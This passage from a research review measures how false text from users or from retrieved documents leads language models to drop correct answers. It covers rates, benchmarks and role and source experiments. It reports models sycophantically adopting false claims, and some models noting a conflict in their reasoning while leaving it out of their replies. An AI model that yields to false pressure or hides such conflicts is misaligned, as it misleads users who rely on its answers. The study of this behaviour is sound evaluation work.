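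A rate that combines changes from right to wrong with changes from wrong to right is hard to interpret. According to *FIGS* (2026), the overall rate in the SycEval benchmark does this. SycEval rebuts a model's answers to mathematical and medical questions with four increasingly strong challenges, from plain contradiction to a fabricated citation, and counts any change in correctness as sycophancy. *PARROT* (2025) reports that SycEval's overall rate is close to 58% and that most of the changes were from wrong to right. Someone who saw only the 58% might conclude that users had talked the models out of correct answers more than half the time.

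In the invented example, false user text overturned 56 right answers and true user text corrected 24 wrong ones, so the overall rate of changed answers would be 80 out of 200, or 40%. If true user text had corrected all 40 wrong answers, the overall rate would have risen to 48%, and the model would have looked worse even though it accepted more corrections. Reporting separate rates for right answers overturned (56 of 160, or 35%) and wrong answers corrected (24 of 40, or 60%) avoids this problem.

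#### Answer-flip rate and log-odds movement

Shapira and colleagues' answer-flip rate is the share of questions on which a model changes its initial answer after a cue. For questions the model first answered correctly, this rate equals the misleading rate, because any change makes the answer wrong. For questions it first answered incorrectly, the flip rate can exceed the correction rate, because the model can replace one wrong answer with another.

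They also measure movement that doesn't change the final answer. If $p$ is the probability that the model gives to an answer, the log-odds of that answer are $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The log-odds movement towards an asserted answer is

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{after}}}{1-p_{\text{after}}} - \ln\frac{p_{\text{before}}}{1-p_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose a false text raises the probability of Lorentz from 2% to 30% while Röntgen stays ahead at 65%. The answer stays the same, but the log-odds of Lorentz rise by 3.0, making the odds about 21 times as high. A second misleading text might now change the answer. An increase from 0.01% to 0.2% also raises the log-odds by 3.0, but it would hardly ever matter in practice.

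Log-odds movement is better for comparing two versions of one model than for comparing different models. False assertions from the user moved the log-odds by 16.4 in Qwen2.5-7B but only 5.6 in Llama-3.1-8B. Yet in a related test, the user's influence flipped slightly fewer answers in Qwen (51%) than in Llama (57%). This is probably because some models give probabilities very close to 0 or 1, where small changes in probability produce large changes in log-odds. Measuring log-odds also requires access to the model's probabilities.

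A misleading rate can't be calculated for questions that have no agreed answer. For these, *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) compares how often a model takes a position when the user suggests it with how often it takes the same position when the user suggests the opposite. The score is the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the first share to the second, so shares of 80% and 40% give a score of about 0.3. It measures how much the user sways the model, but not whether the model's answer is wrong.

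Such ratios become unstable when the lower share is near zero. Bhalla and Gligorić add one millionth to each share to avoid dividing by zero, which limits the score to 6, and one model scored 5.97 under one type of wording. With their 500 prompts, if the model had given even one response for the position under the opposite suggestion, its score would have been at most about 2.7. The model therefore gave no such responses, and its exact score depends mostly on the choice of one millionth.

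### When models know different questions

Because each model has its own set of initially correct answers, the ranking of two models can depend on which questions the comparison includes. Here is another invented example with 200 questions and false text from the user.

| Questions | Model A misled | Model B misled |
|---|---|---|
| All that the model first got right | 56 of 160 (35%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
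| Those that both got right | 18 of 90 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Those that only this model got right | 38 of 70 (54%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |

Model A is clearly harder to mislead than model B on the 90 questions that both models answer correctly without misleading input. Model A is still misled on a larger share of all the questions it initially answers correctly, because these include 70 that model B gets wrong from the start and that therefore don't count toward model B's rate. Model A abandons more than half of its correct answers to those 70 questions when misled, probably because they are about obscure facts that it can barely recall.

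Comparing models on the questions they all answered correctly is the better guide to which one resists false text more firmly, because they all get the same task. However, the weakest model determines which questions remain, and each added model shrinks the set and tilts it towards famous facts. To select examples for an experiment on internal model weights, Shapira and colleagues kept only questions that both of their open models had answered correctly. This is practical for two models, but may leave too few questions to measure anything if there are ten.

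The number of answers that remain correct also matters when choosing a model for a product. After the false text is added, model A keeps 104 of its initially correct answers and model B keeps 70. Model A is better by this measure, even though its misleading rate over all its own questions is higher.

Comparing the user-document gap between two models requires a separate test, because the gaps may be about the same size even if the interval for model A's gap excludes zero and the interval for model B's includes it. The researcher should subtract one model's gap from the other's on the questions both models were given, and bootstrap that difference.

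#### Other ways to change a denominator or a count

How false answers are generated can also affect which questions are included in the calculation. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) gives no sycophancy rate for TriviaQA, a set of open questions. The experiment generated wrong answers automatically and used a language model to filter them, so the number of usable questions depended on how often the procedure could produce a sensible wrong answer. The paper treats this number as a property of the procedure, not of the model being tested.

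For MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the same paper does report a rate, counting a question if at least one of the stated wrong opinions flips the answer. This is a reasonable way to test whether a model is vulnerable at all, but it produces higher figures than a single attempt. If three wrong opinions each had an independent 20% chance of flipping the answer, at least one would succeed on about 49% of questions. A fair comparison has to give each model and each channel the same number of attempts.

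### Why a misleading rate needs a correction rate

Wu and colleagues' objection to tests with only false context also applies to the misleading rate. A model that never changes its answer has a perfect misleading rate of 0%, but its correction rate is also 0%. A model that accepts every text scores 100% on both. Neither model distinguishes true text from false, which is clear only when the two rates are considered together.

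In the tests by Shapira and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, against 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. When a credible source made the suggestion, Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, against 98% for Sonnet 5. These percentages are not the same as misleading rates, because half of the questions paired a wrong initial answer with a correct suggestion, so they combine harmful and helpful changes. A low adoption rate in this test could therefore mean good judgment or general reluctance to change.

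How much each rate matters depends on how often the added text is true. Let $p$ be the share of questions that the model first gets right and $t$ the share of added texts that are true. For simplicity, assume that true text never spoils a right answer and false text never repairs a wrong one. Adding the text then changes accuracy by

$$t(1-p)C - (1-t)pM$$

The first term is the gain from corrections and the second is the loss from being misled. They balance when

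$$t = \frac{pM}{pM + (1-p)C}$$

In the invented example, $p$ is 0.8. Documents have a misleading rate of 50% and a correction rate of 80%, so they improve accuracy only if more than 71% of them are true. For user text, with rates of 35% and 60%, the threshold is 70%. Documents misled the model much more often than user text did, but they also corrected it more often, so the two sources need to be about equally reliable to improve accuracy. The gap of −15 points in misleading rates alone would make documents seem far more dangerous.

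If the two rates are equal, the threshold is $p$. For example, a model that is right 80% of the time and accepts everything it reads benefits only from text that is right more than 80% of the time.

### How to count abstentions and answers that report both claims

For free-text replies, a workable rule is to score the answer that the reply endorses and to record separately whether it mentions the conflict.

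| Reply after a false text names Lorentz | Score |
|---|---|
| "Röntgen." | Right |
| "The page names Lorentz, but Röntgen won in 1901." | Right, conflict reported |
| "Lorentz, though some sources name Röntgen." | Misled, conflict reported |
| "Marie Curie." | Misled, but not to the asserted answer |
| "The sources disagree between Röntgen and Lorentz." | Undecided |
| "I cannot tell." | Abstained |

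Undecided replies and abstentions are not wrong answers, so they don't belong in the numerator of the misleading rate. A researcher should still report them, because the model no longer gives the correct answer it had. Suppose that in the invented example, 4 of the user's 56 flips and 12 of the document's 80 were really undecided replies or abstentions that coarse scoring had counted as wrong. The misleading rates would fall from 35% to 32.5% for the user and from 50% to 42.5% for the document, and the gap would shrink from −15 to −10 points. The original 35% and 50% would then measure how often the model lost a correct answer, whether or not a wrong one replaced it.

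Whether the number of wrong answers or the number of lost correct answers matters more depends on the use. An abstention is about as useless as a wrong answer to a trivia question, but much safer than a wrong answer about the dose of a medicine. A paired test needs a yes-or-no outcome for each question, so the researcher should run it once for wrong answers and once for lost correct answers.

Undecided and abstaining replies should stay in the denominator. Dropping them would remove different questions from each channel, so the two channels would no longer be compared on the same questions. In the example, 156 questions would remain for the user and 148 for the documents.

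Initial abstentions need their own category. If a model first says it doesn't know who won a prize and then answers correctly from a document, it had no wrong answer to correct. Including these cases in the correction rate would make a model seem open to correction when it had only supplied a missing answer. A change from a wrong answer to "I cannot tell" also needs a separate count, because it is an improvement but not a correction.

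## Whether false text from the user or from the documents misleads more

Experiments disagree on whether false text from the user or from documents misleads models more. Li and colleagues found that false text caused more errors when it came from the user than when it came from a database. Shapira and colleagues found that a false claim changed the answers of 2026 frontier models more often when the prompt attributed it to an expert, a textbook or a lookup tool than when the prompt presented it as the user's own belief. The two experiments differ in design as well as in the age of their models, and the design differences explain a good part of the conflict.

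### Full passages from the user and from a database

Li and colleagues took questions from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions on Wikipedia articles, and kept those whose answers were names, dates or numbers. In each prompt, they attributed a true passage to one source and a false passage to the other, and they tested both assignments. The six models were ChatGPT-3.5, Gemma, Mistral, Vicuna and two sizes of Llama 2, all now old.

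The table gives the share of questions that each model answered wrongly when the database text came first. The last two columns give the gap between the two error rates, in percentage points, for each order of the texts.

| Model | Errors with false user text | Errors with false database text | Gap, database first | Gap, user first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 32.8% | 9.7% | +23.1 | +1.5 |
| Mistral | 19.8% | 2.5% | +17.3 | +11.4 |
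| Llama 2 7B | 24.1% | 7.9% | +16.2 | +12.1 |
| Gemma | 24.6% | 10.5% | +14.1 | +12.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 16.1% | 7.2% | +8.9 | +5.0 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 11.6% | 5.4% | +6.2 | +5.6 |

Every model made more errors when the false text came from the user than when it came from the database. In the standard order, with the database text first, the average error rate was 21.5% for false user text and 7.2% for false database text. The paper describes the difference as up to threefold in extreme cases, but Mistral's ratio in this table is close to eight, mainly because false database text caused so few errors in that model.

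Each prompt also contained a true passage, so both error rates reflect the same preference. A model that favours the user's text tends to make errors when the user is wrong and avoid them when the database is wrong. The error rates differed by 14 points on average, so this preference determined the answer to about one question in seven, on balance. The models answered most questions correctly whichever passage was false.

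#### What else differed between the two passages

The standard prompt placed the user's passage next to the question. When the researchers put the user's text first instead, the average gap fell from 14.3 points to 8.1, so order explains only part of the result. If the effects of source and order simply add up, source accounts for about 11 points, and order adds about 3 in the standard prompt and subtracts about 3 when the user's text comes first.

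This check may not have removed the advantage of being next to the question. The user's passage and the question were in one block of text. If the researchers moved the whole block, the user's passage stayed beside the question and only the database text changed position. The paper's list of prompts doesn't include the rearranged version, so it is hard to tell whether they did this.

A bigger problem is that the user's passage came with the request "Please read the following paragraphs and answer my questions", while the database passage came with no request. A model that answers from the user's passage may just be doing what the user asked. The system instruction did tell the model to use all the information below it, but the user's request pointed specifically to the user's passage.

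#### Which false answers widened the gap

The researchers also tested a newer model, Llama-3-8B, on 1,000 items for each kind of replacement. When the wrong answer was another entity of the same category, false user text led to errors on 21.5% of questions and false database text on 6.1%. When it came from a different category, such as a day of the week in place of a vehicle, the rates fell to 6.5% and 2.1%. Aliases, which are not really false, led to error rates of 12.8% in user text and 4.2% in database text.

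Li and colleagues conclude that plausible replacements make the bias worse, and the gap was indeed larger for plausible replacements (15.4 percentage points) than for absurd ones (4.4 points). But false user text caused between three and three and a half times as many errors as false database text for all three kinds of replacement. Plausible answers may therefore make models err more often in general, while the relative preference for the user stays about the same.

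Among the plausible replacements, wrong numbers caused more errors and a larger bias than wrong locations or organisations. The paper attributes this to numbers having few ties to the text around them. A model can detect from context that New York has replaced Egypt in a passage about deserts and pyramids, but a passage that dates the first Nobel Prize to 1903 instead of 1901 reads equally well. This fits the idea that the source label matters most when the content offers no other reason to choose.

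The same researchers tried a subtler kind of false text, which they call a follow-up conflict. They had a language model continue the true passage with an invented later event that points to a wrong answer. In their example, the original passage says Beyoncé was lead singer of Destiny's Child. In the continuation, she secretly revives an earlier group, Girl's Tyme, after her initial success. Such continuations misled the models more often than swapped names did. The researchers attribute this to the two passages reading as one coherent story, with the model answering from the later part.

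A reader might well do the same. If one document names a company's chief executive and another describes a later change of leadership, the second usually deserves more weight. A follow-up conflict exploits this habit. It shows that false text can mislead without openly contradicting the true text, but it is little help in judging whether users or documents are more persuasive.

### The same text in different message roles

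Han and colleagues asked more narrowly whether a model adopts false text more readily from a user message or an assistant message. They used 1,464 multiple-choice questions from BoolQ (yes-or-no questions), Natural Questions, and TruthfulQA (questions that target common misconceptions). Each question came with a persuasive text for one wrong option. One question was which state was the first in the United States. The right answer is Delaware, but the false text argues for Virginia because English colonists founded Jamestown there in 1607.

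The first user message contained the question and the options. The second message contained the false text under the heading "Document", and a final user message asked for the correct answer. The two versions differed only in whether the second message had the user or the assistant role. The test was run on six instruction-tuned models, which developers had trained further on examples of instructions and good responses.

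The table shows how many percentage points more often the models adopted a false answer from the user message than one from the assistant message. Each figure is an average over the three question sets, and a negative figure means that the assistant message misled the model more often.

| Model | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16.8 | +17.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | +6.6 | +0.9 |
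| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +24.5 | +11.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +3.8 | −1.0 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +2.7 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.1 | −7.3 |

One paragraph of false text misled five of the six models more when it was in the user message than when it was in the retrieved documents, on all three question sets. The exception was Qwen2.5. With two other styles of false text, one appealing to credibility and the other to emotion, the differences for Qwen2.5 were small and went in both directions.

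With three paragraphs, the difference almost disappeared in three models. It halved in Llama-3-8B and stayed about the same in GPT-4o, while Qwen favoured the assistant message even more. More false text didn't consistently raise the misleading rate, so length changed the relative influence of the two roles more than it changed how often the models were misled overall. Han and colleagues don't determine why.

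These results apply only loosely to retrieval. In an ordinary conversation, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier replies, so false text placed there resembles something the model has already said. Retrieved passages usually arrive in a system, user or tool message, and of these the experiment tested only the user message as a separate place for the document. The model could not have distinguished a retrieved passage in a user message from the user's document in this test. The experiment is good evidence about message roles and can help developers decide where to put documents, but it doesn't compare false text from users with false text from retrieved documents.

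### Claims credited to better and worse sources

Shapira and colleagues tested two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5, on questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They took each question that a model had answered correctly and added one sentence in favour of a wrong option. They varied only the person or source to which the sentence was attributed.

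The sources in their main comparison were:

- the user, as in "I believe the answer is" followed by the option
- an unnamed third party, such as a friend or "someone else"
- an expert, such as a professor who teaches the subject
- an authoritative reference, such as a textbook or a peer-reviewed work
- several independent sources that agree
- a lookup tool that the model itself called

Credible outside sources swayed the models far more often than the user's own belief did, and the user's belief swayed them more often than the unnamed third party's. The lookup tool's answer was among the most influential. The patterns were broadly similar when the challenge came after the model had already answered, though the size of the effects varied between models.

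In this ranking, the user's opinion counts for more than a friend's, though neither comes with any evidence. So these models do give extra weight to the user, but a sentence that mentions a professor has a much larger effect.

#### What happens when the source states its own record

In another test, the prompt gave the source's past accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. Models followed the source's false suggestion more often when the stated accuracy was higher. A small calculation shows that some of this increase is reasonable.

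Suppose a question has ten options and a model is 80% sure of its own answer, with the other 20% spread evenly over the remaining nine. A source names one of those nine. Assume that the source is right with probability $r$ and that its errors are spread evenly too. The odds in favour of the source's answer over the model's own are then

$$\frac{\tfrac{0.2}{9}\, r}{0.8 \cdot \tfrac{1-r}{9}} = \frac{r}{4(1-r)}$$

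If the source is right 90% of the time, the odds are 2.25 to 1 in its favor, so the model should switch. The odds fall to 1 to 4 for a source that is right half the time and 1 to 16 for one that is right 20% of the time, so in both cases the model should keep its answer. A model that follows the 90% source and turns out to be wrong still made a reasonable choice, but following the 20% source would be an error of judgment, at least for a model this confident.

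When a prompt says that a source is excellent and the source is wrong, a high misleading rate may partly reflect the model's reasonable trust in that description. The rate therefore doesn't show that the model gives the same weight to any page a search returns, which matters when comparing false text in documents with false text from users.

#### Direct conflict between the user and a source

The researchers also put two wrong answers in one prompt, for example one from a university professor and one from the user. They swapped the answers between the two sources and varied the order of the sentences. When a model abandoned its own answer, it sided with the more trustworthy source more than with the user, often by a large margin.

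#### Does the user's presence matter?

A common explanation of sycophancy is that models learn to win the user's approval. If so, a model should agree less when the user will never see the reply. Shapira and colleagues told the model either that the user would see its answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. In both cases, they told it that only factual correctness counted.

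The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both versions. This would also happen if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers added two checks. They asked the models who would receive the answer, and gave them a side task in which one choice earned points only if the user received the reply. The best choice depended on who received the reply, so the models' choices could show whether they used that information.

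The test makes it less likely that the model is deliberately flattering a user who is watching. But training that rewards agreement could still have produced the behaviour as a habit that persists whatever the prompt says about the audience.

#### Most of these claims came through the user channel

The mentions of the professor, the textbook and the independent experts were all in the user's message, so they count as user input. The main comparison is therefore between a user who states only a belief and a user who cites a source.

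Only the lookup tool was a separate channel. The researchers compared its result with a version in which the user reported that a tool had returned the same answer. The user's report influenced most models nearly as much as the real tool result. This comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the channel on frontier models, and it suggests that the channel has little effect when the stated origin is the same.

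However, the tool was unusual. It was named "lookup_answer", its description said that it looked up the answer to the current question, and it returned a single option. To a model, this probably looks like an answer key. A search engine returns web pages without labeling them as the answer, so the result may overstate how readily models follow retrieved text.

#### A plain "user" or "document" label

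*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) compared user and document assertions without giving either source impressive credentials. It tested 27 models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families on everyday knowledge and school mathematics. The prompts placed short assertions before the question and credited them to the user or to a document in matched wording. The experiment included single assertions, agreeing pairs and conflicting pairs.

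In 39 of 54 combinations of model and question set (72%), the document's assertion had more influence than the user's. The preference was usually mild. The ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 0.90, where 1 means equal influence, and ranged from 0.43 to 1.55. The paper defines this ratio by how much a correct assertion from each source helps the model, so it is only indirect evidence about false text.

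The paper's figures on false assertions are more relevant. In the paper's example, a model that first had the right answer kept it 41% of the time when the user made a false assertion and 31% of the time when a document did. The misleading rates are therefore 59% for the user and 69% for documents, a user-document gap of −10 points. Documents also corrected the model's mistakes slightly more often than the user did, at 90% against 87%.

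Even text labelled simply as a document can therefore influence answers more than a statement from the user. The difference is far smaller than the results for professors and textbooks might suggest, and in a sizeable minority of combinations the user's statement had more influence.

### What instruction tuning changes

Han and colleagues argue that instruction tuning makes models more receptive to false text from the user. To test this, they repeated their experiment on the base versions of the four open models. A base model has learned to predict text but hasn't had the training that turns it into a chat assistant. The figures below again show, in percentage points, how much more often one paragraph of false text misled the model when it was in the user message than when it was in the assistant message.

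| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | −9.1 | +24.5 | +33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −11.7 | +3.8 | +15.5 |
| Mistral 7B | −5.9 | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −11.2 | −3.1 | +8.1 |

All four base models adopted false text more often from the assistant message than from the user message. After tuning, three of them adopted it more often from the user message. The difference between Qwen2.5's two rates shifted in the same direction, by about as much as Mistral's. The paper treats Qwen2.5 as an exception because it still adopted false text more often from the assistant message, but it had also started with a larger difference than the other models.

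The comparison has a weakness that is hard to avoid. Base models have no standard conversation format, so the researchers made up their own markers for user and assistant text and ended the prompt with the start of an assistant reply for the model to complete. A base model is likely to continue in line with the text under the same marker, and that alone could make it favour the assistant's text. Some of the change after tuning may therefore come from the change of format.

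#### Newer evidence on the stages of training

Yang and colleagues measured sycophancy in three families of open models after each stage of training. The table shows the share of correct answers that the models changed to wrong ones on SycEval, the benchmark of rebuttals described earlier.

| Model | Base | After instruction tuning | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 42.6% |
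| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.7% |

Tuning seems to reduce some forms of agreement with users while increasing others. Instruction tuning made all three models less likely to abandon a correct answer. OLMo 3 abandoned correct answers more often after later stages, but its final version still did so less often than the base model. Agreement with users' opinions on politics and philosophy increased, however. In Tülu 3, for example, it rose from 72% in the base model to 85% after instruction tuning and 94% in the final version.

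This seems to contradict the results on false documents. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, tuned models in all four families adopted false text from a user message more often than their base models did. The contrast is clearest for Llama 3.1, because Tülu 3 starts from the same base model. Meta's tuned version adopted the false text 81% of the time on average, against 50% for the base, while the Tülu version gave in to false rebuttals less often than its base.

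The task probably accounts for much of this. In the document experiment, the system prompt told the model to answer from the document, and instruction tuning trains models to follow instructions. A rebuttal contains no such instruction. The training data also differed. Yang and colleagues had to filter out many incoherent replies from base models, which makes the starting rates less certain.

Their study has no document or assistant condition, so it doesn't test whether tuning changes the relative weight models give to different message roles. The evidence that tuning shifts weight from assistant messages to user messages therefore still comes from one experiment with four small models. At least for questions of fact, the newer work gives little support to the broader claim that tuning makes models gullible towards users.

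#### Tuning can favour documents too

*How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* also compared models before and after tuning, and found a shift towards documents. In the Llama family, the average ratio of user influence to document influence fell from 1.19 to 0.85, so the models went from favoring the user to favoring documents. In the Qwen3 family, the ratio fell from 0.95 to 0.84. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering favored documents more strongly than the same models without reasoning.

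This is compatible with a shift towards user messages, because the two experiments varied different things. One moved a document between a user message and an assistant message, while the other kept all the text in one user message and changed only the words that named its source. Tuning could teach a model to give user messages more weight than its own earlier replies, and documents more weight than a person's opinion. Both effects would then make the model more likely to follow retrieved passages placed in a user message, whether the passages are true or false.

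### Why the results disagree

The main design differences are easiest to see side by side.

| Study | False text | What changed between versions | Opposing text | More misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A passage | "User" or "database" label, place in the prompt, request to read | A true passage | User |
| Han and colleagues | One to three paragraphs | Message role | None | User message, in five of six models |
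| Shapira and colleagues | One sentence or a tool result | Named source or tool | None, or another false claim | Credible source or tool |
| *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* | A short assertion | "User" or "document" label | None, or an assertion from the other source | Document, usually by a little |

#### Passages and bare assertions

The source label should matter most for a bare assertion, which gives a model little else to assess. A passage contains details that the model can respond to instead. The 27-model comparison tested this with two versions of each assertion, one that only named an answer and one that made a claim fitted to the question.

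With bare answers, the ratio of user influence to document influence averaged 0.85 on everyday knowledge and 0.84 on mathematics. With the fitted claims, it rose to 0.97 and 0.99, so presenting a claim as a document gave it almost no extra influence. The models also relied less on their own knowledge, which suggests that the fitted claims were more persuasive than bare answers whether they came from the user or a document.

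This explains why an experiment with full passages might find no preference for documents, but not why Li and colleagues found a clear preference for the user, since a ratio near 1 means no preference either way.

The frontier-model experiment also understated the user's influence because the user gave no reasons, only "I believe the answer is" followed by an option. In further tests on two small open models, Shapira and colleagues had the user add a weak reason, such as that the wording of the question ruled out the other choices. Qwen2.5-7B changed its correct answer 72% of the time after a challenge with a reason and 38% of the time after one without. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 90% and 85%. A user who pastes a whole article may be even more persuasive, but none of these studies tested that on the frontier models.

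#### A plain label and a named authority

The label "peer-reviewed reference" indicates that experts have checked a passage, whereas "database" only identifies where it came from. In Kumar's experiment, described earlier, a single note crediting a wrong answer to a verified source could overturn most of a model's correct answers. The stated accuracy figures show that frontier models are also sensitive to how a source is described.

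The difference in labels therefore explains why credible sources had so much more influence than the user in one study. It is less useful for explaining why the studies disagree about which source has more influence. A plain "document" label had slightly more influence than the user in most of the 27-model comparison, while a plain "database" label had less influence than the user throughout the older experiment. Something other than prestige must explain the difference between these two results.

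#### Position and the request to read

The order of the two texts can account for part of that difference. The 27-model comparison averaged results over both orders, and Shapira and colleagues varied the order in their direct conflicts, so order alone can't explain the preference for outside sources in either study. In the older experiment, order explained about 3 points of a gap that averaged 11 points with both orders weighted equally.

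The user's request to read the passage seems the best explanation for much of the rest. Instructions about which source to use strongly affect models. In the 27-model study, a Qwen3 model told to answer only from the user's assertion, or only from the document's, relied more on the one named in the instruction. The request in the older prompt was milder, but it appeared in every trial and always favoured the user. It would also explain why the preference appeared in all six models and in both orders.

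This remains a guess, because Li and colleagues didn't run a version in which the system used the same words to ask the model to read the database passage, or one in which the user asked the question without that request. Either would be easy to add to their test.

#### The baseline and the opposing text

The older experiment didn't require the models to answer correctly without help first, so small cues such as labels could decide the outcome. The frontier models had already answered correctly without help, so a false claim had to change a correct answer.

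This difference affects the size of the rates, but it probably doesn't reverse their order, because each experiment used the same kind of baseline for both sources. Adding an opposing text doesn't reverse the order either, at least in the frontier models. They followed a credible source more often than the user, both when the prompt contained only one of them and when the two contradicted each other. However, both claims in that conflict were false, whereas one passage in the older test was true, so the two tests aren't equivalent.

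#### The age of the models

Results from the same models in different experiments count against the conclusion that old models rely on what users say and new ones rely on documents.

GPT-4o adopted false text 17 percentage points more often from a user message than from an assistant message. In the 27-model comparison, GPT-4o gave more weight to documents than to users, with user-to-document ratios of 0.75 on everyday knowledge and 0.46 on mathematics. The tuned Llama-3-8B leaned towards the user on everyday knowledge (1.09) and towards documents on mathematics (0.65). Yet Li and colleagues found that false user text caused over three times as many errors as false database text in a Llama-3-8B model.

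Older models give more weight to credible sources than to the user, much as frontier models do. Shapira and colleagues tested two 2024 models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A false claim changed Llama's log-odds by 6.5 when it came from a reliable source and by 5.6 when it came from the user. For Qwen, the changes were 25.0 and 16.4.

Newer training may still have strengthened the preference for documents, since models shift towards documents after tuning and Qwen3 models shift further when they reason first. But an experiment's design can change a single model's preference from the user to the document, so we cannot safely attribute much of the preference to a model's age.

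The evidence so far suggests that what a prompt says about a text matters more than which channel delivers it. A user's unsupported opinion is usually less persuasive than a credible source, but a user who supplies a full passage and asks for an answer from it can outweigh an ordinary database. In the clearest test of the channel alone, which compared a tool's result with the user's report of that result, the tool had only a small advantage in most models.

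### The comparison that no study has made

None of these studies gave current frontier models the same false passage both as pasted user text and as a real search result. The experiment with matched passages used old models and put both texts in one prompt, with labels in place of separate channels. The frontier-model experiment had a real tool channel, but the tool returned a single answer instead of a passage. The experiment on message roles used full paragraphs but no retrieval, and the 27-model comparison used short assertions in a user message.

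The missing experiment would apply the matched design described earlier to current models. The user would supply a paragraph naming Lorentz in half of the trials, and a search tool would return the same paragraph in the other half, with the same named publisher each time and no request to rely on it. A second round could add, one at a time, a user's request to answer from the paragraph and a search tool's description of its sources.

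## What makes a false retrieved document succeed

Even when the user asks a neutral question, false documents range from misleading a model almost every time to hardly ever doing so. How often a document misleads the model depends on how wrong the document is, the model's confidence in its own answer, what the other retrieved passages contain, and how the prompt labels them.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

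Wu and colleagues studied the first two factors in *ClashEval* (2024), using 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, Olympic records, dates, names and places. They altered the answer on each reference page by varying amounts. For doses, records and news figures, they multiplied the true number by each of ten values between 0.1 and 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. For names and places, they had a language model write a slight, a significant and a comical alteration, such as changing Bob Green to Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle and Blob Lawnface.

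The first three columns of figures below cover questions that a model answered correctly without the page. The last column covers questions that it answered wrongly without the page, and for which the page was correct.

| Model | Adopted the page's false answer | Gave some other reply | Lost the correct answer (total) | Adopted the page's correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 10.2% | 41.5% | 90.1% |
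| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 16.3% | 56.4% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 49.0% | 12.2% | 61.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.2% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 6.5% | 67.3% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 13.7% | 76.3% | 84.1% |

Only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 adopted false answers more than 60% of the time, the rate given in the paper's summary. Claude Opus adopted them about half as often as GPT-4o.

All six models adopted correct answers more often than false ones. Some of this difference would appear even if the models couldn't distinguish true documents from false ones, because models tend to have less confidence in their own wrong answers, and low-confidence answers are easier to change.

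Models adopted the page's answer less often the further it was from their own. GPT-4o, which had answered 20 mg to the olanzapine question, repeated the page's answer when it was 45 mg but not when it was 300 mg. The rates in the table therefore depend on the mix of small and large alterations, and would have been higher if all the alterations had been small.

To measure confidence, the researchers took the probabilities that a model had given to each token of its answer before it saw the page, and averaged their logarithms. As a probability, this is

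$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n)^{1/n}$$

where $p_1$ to $p_n$ are the probabilities of the answer's $n$ tokens. An answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a confidence of 0.6. In all six subject areas, models adopted the page's answer less often when their confidence was high. The slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, so a rise in confidence from 30% to 90% went with a fall in adoption of between 6 and 27 percentage points.

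Together, the two relations suggest that a false document is most likely to succeed when the model is unsure of its own answer and the document's answer is close to it. A model that half remembers the year of a village census will probably accept a page that is off by a few years, but a model that is sure the answer is Röntgen will probably ignore a page that gives an absurd made-up name. Wu and colleagues fitted the two relations separately, so their results don't show whether a slightly wrong document can overturn a confident answer.

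A model's confidence is a poor guide to whether it should keep its own answer when a retrieved document contradicts it. GPT-4o's average confidence was 85% on names, where it was right 45% of the time, and 50% on Olympic records, where it was right 63% of the time. A false document would probably have overturned its correct answers about records more easily than a true document overturned its wrong answers about names.

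### Newer models

Models released in 2026 still adopt false answers from plausible documents. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on 86 questions about health, psychology and economics. Every model had answered each question correctly at least 80% of the time without help. A language model then wrote an encyclopedia-style article supporting the most plausible wrong option for each question. The tested models read the article, chose an option and justified their choice in a few sentences.

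Overall, the models chose the false article's option in most cases, though GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 did so less often than the others. On FaithEval, an older benchmark whose false texts openly contradict well-known facts, the models adopted the false answer less than half the time. This agrees with the ClashEval result on error size.

The models mentioned in only about a third of their replies that the article conflicted with their prior knowledge. Gemini and the two open models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the reply. The models were misled most often by the psychology articles, which they also flagged least often. A plausible article can therefore change the answer without any warning to the reader.

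Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, found even higher rates with much weaker evidence. Each question came after one false sentence about the same fact, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter". Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, and GPT-5.5 gave it 98.4% of the time.

The 450 questions include obscure ones that the models may never have been able to answer, so these rates don't measure how often the models were misled. The sentence also had no source and was in the user's message, so the models may have treated the question as a reading exercise. In a second version, where the model first gave its own answer and then read that a new source disagreed, the rates fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5.

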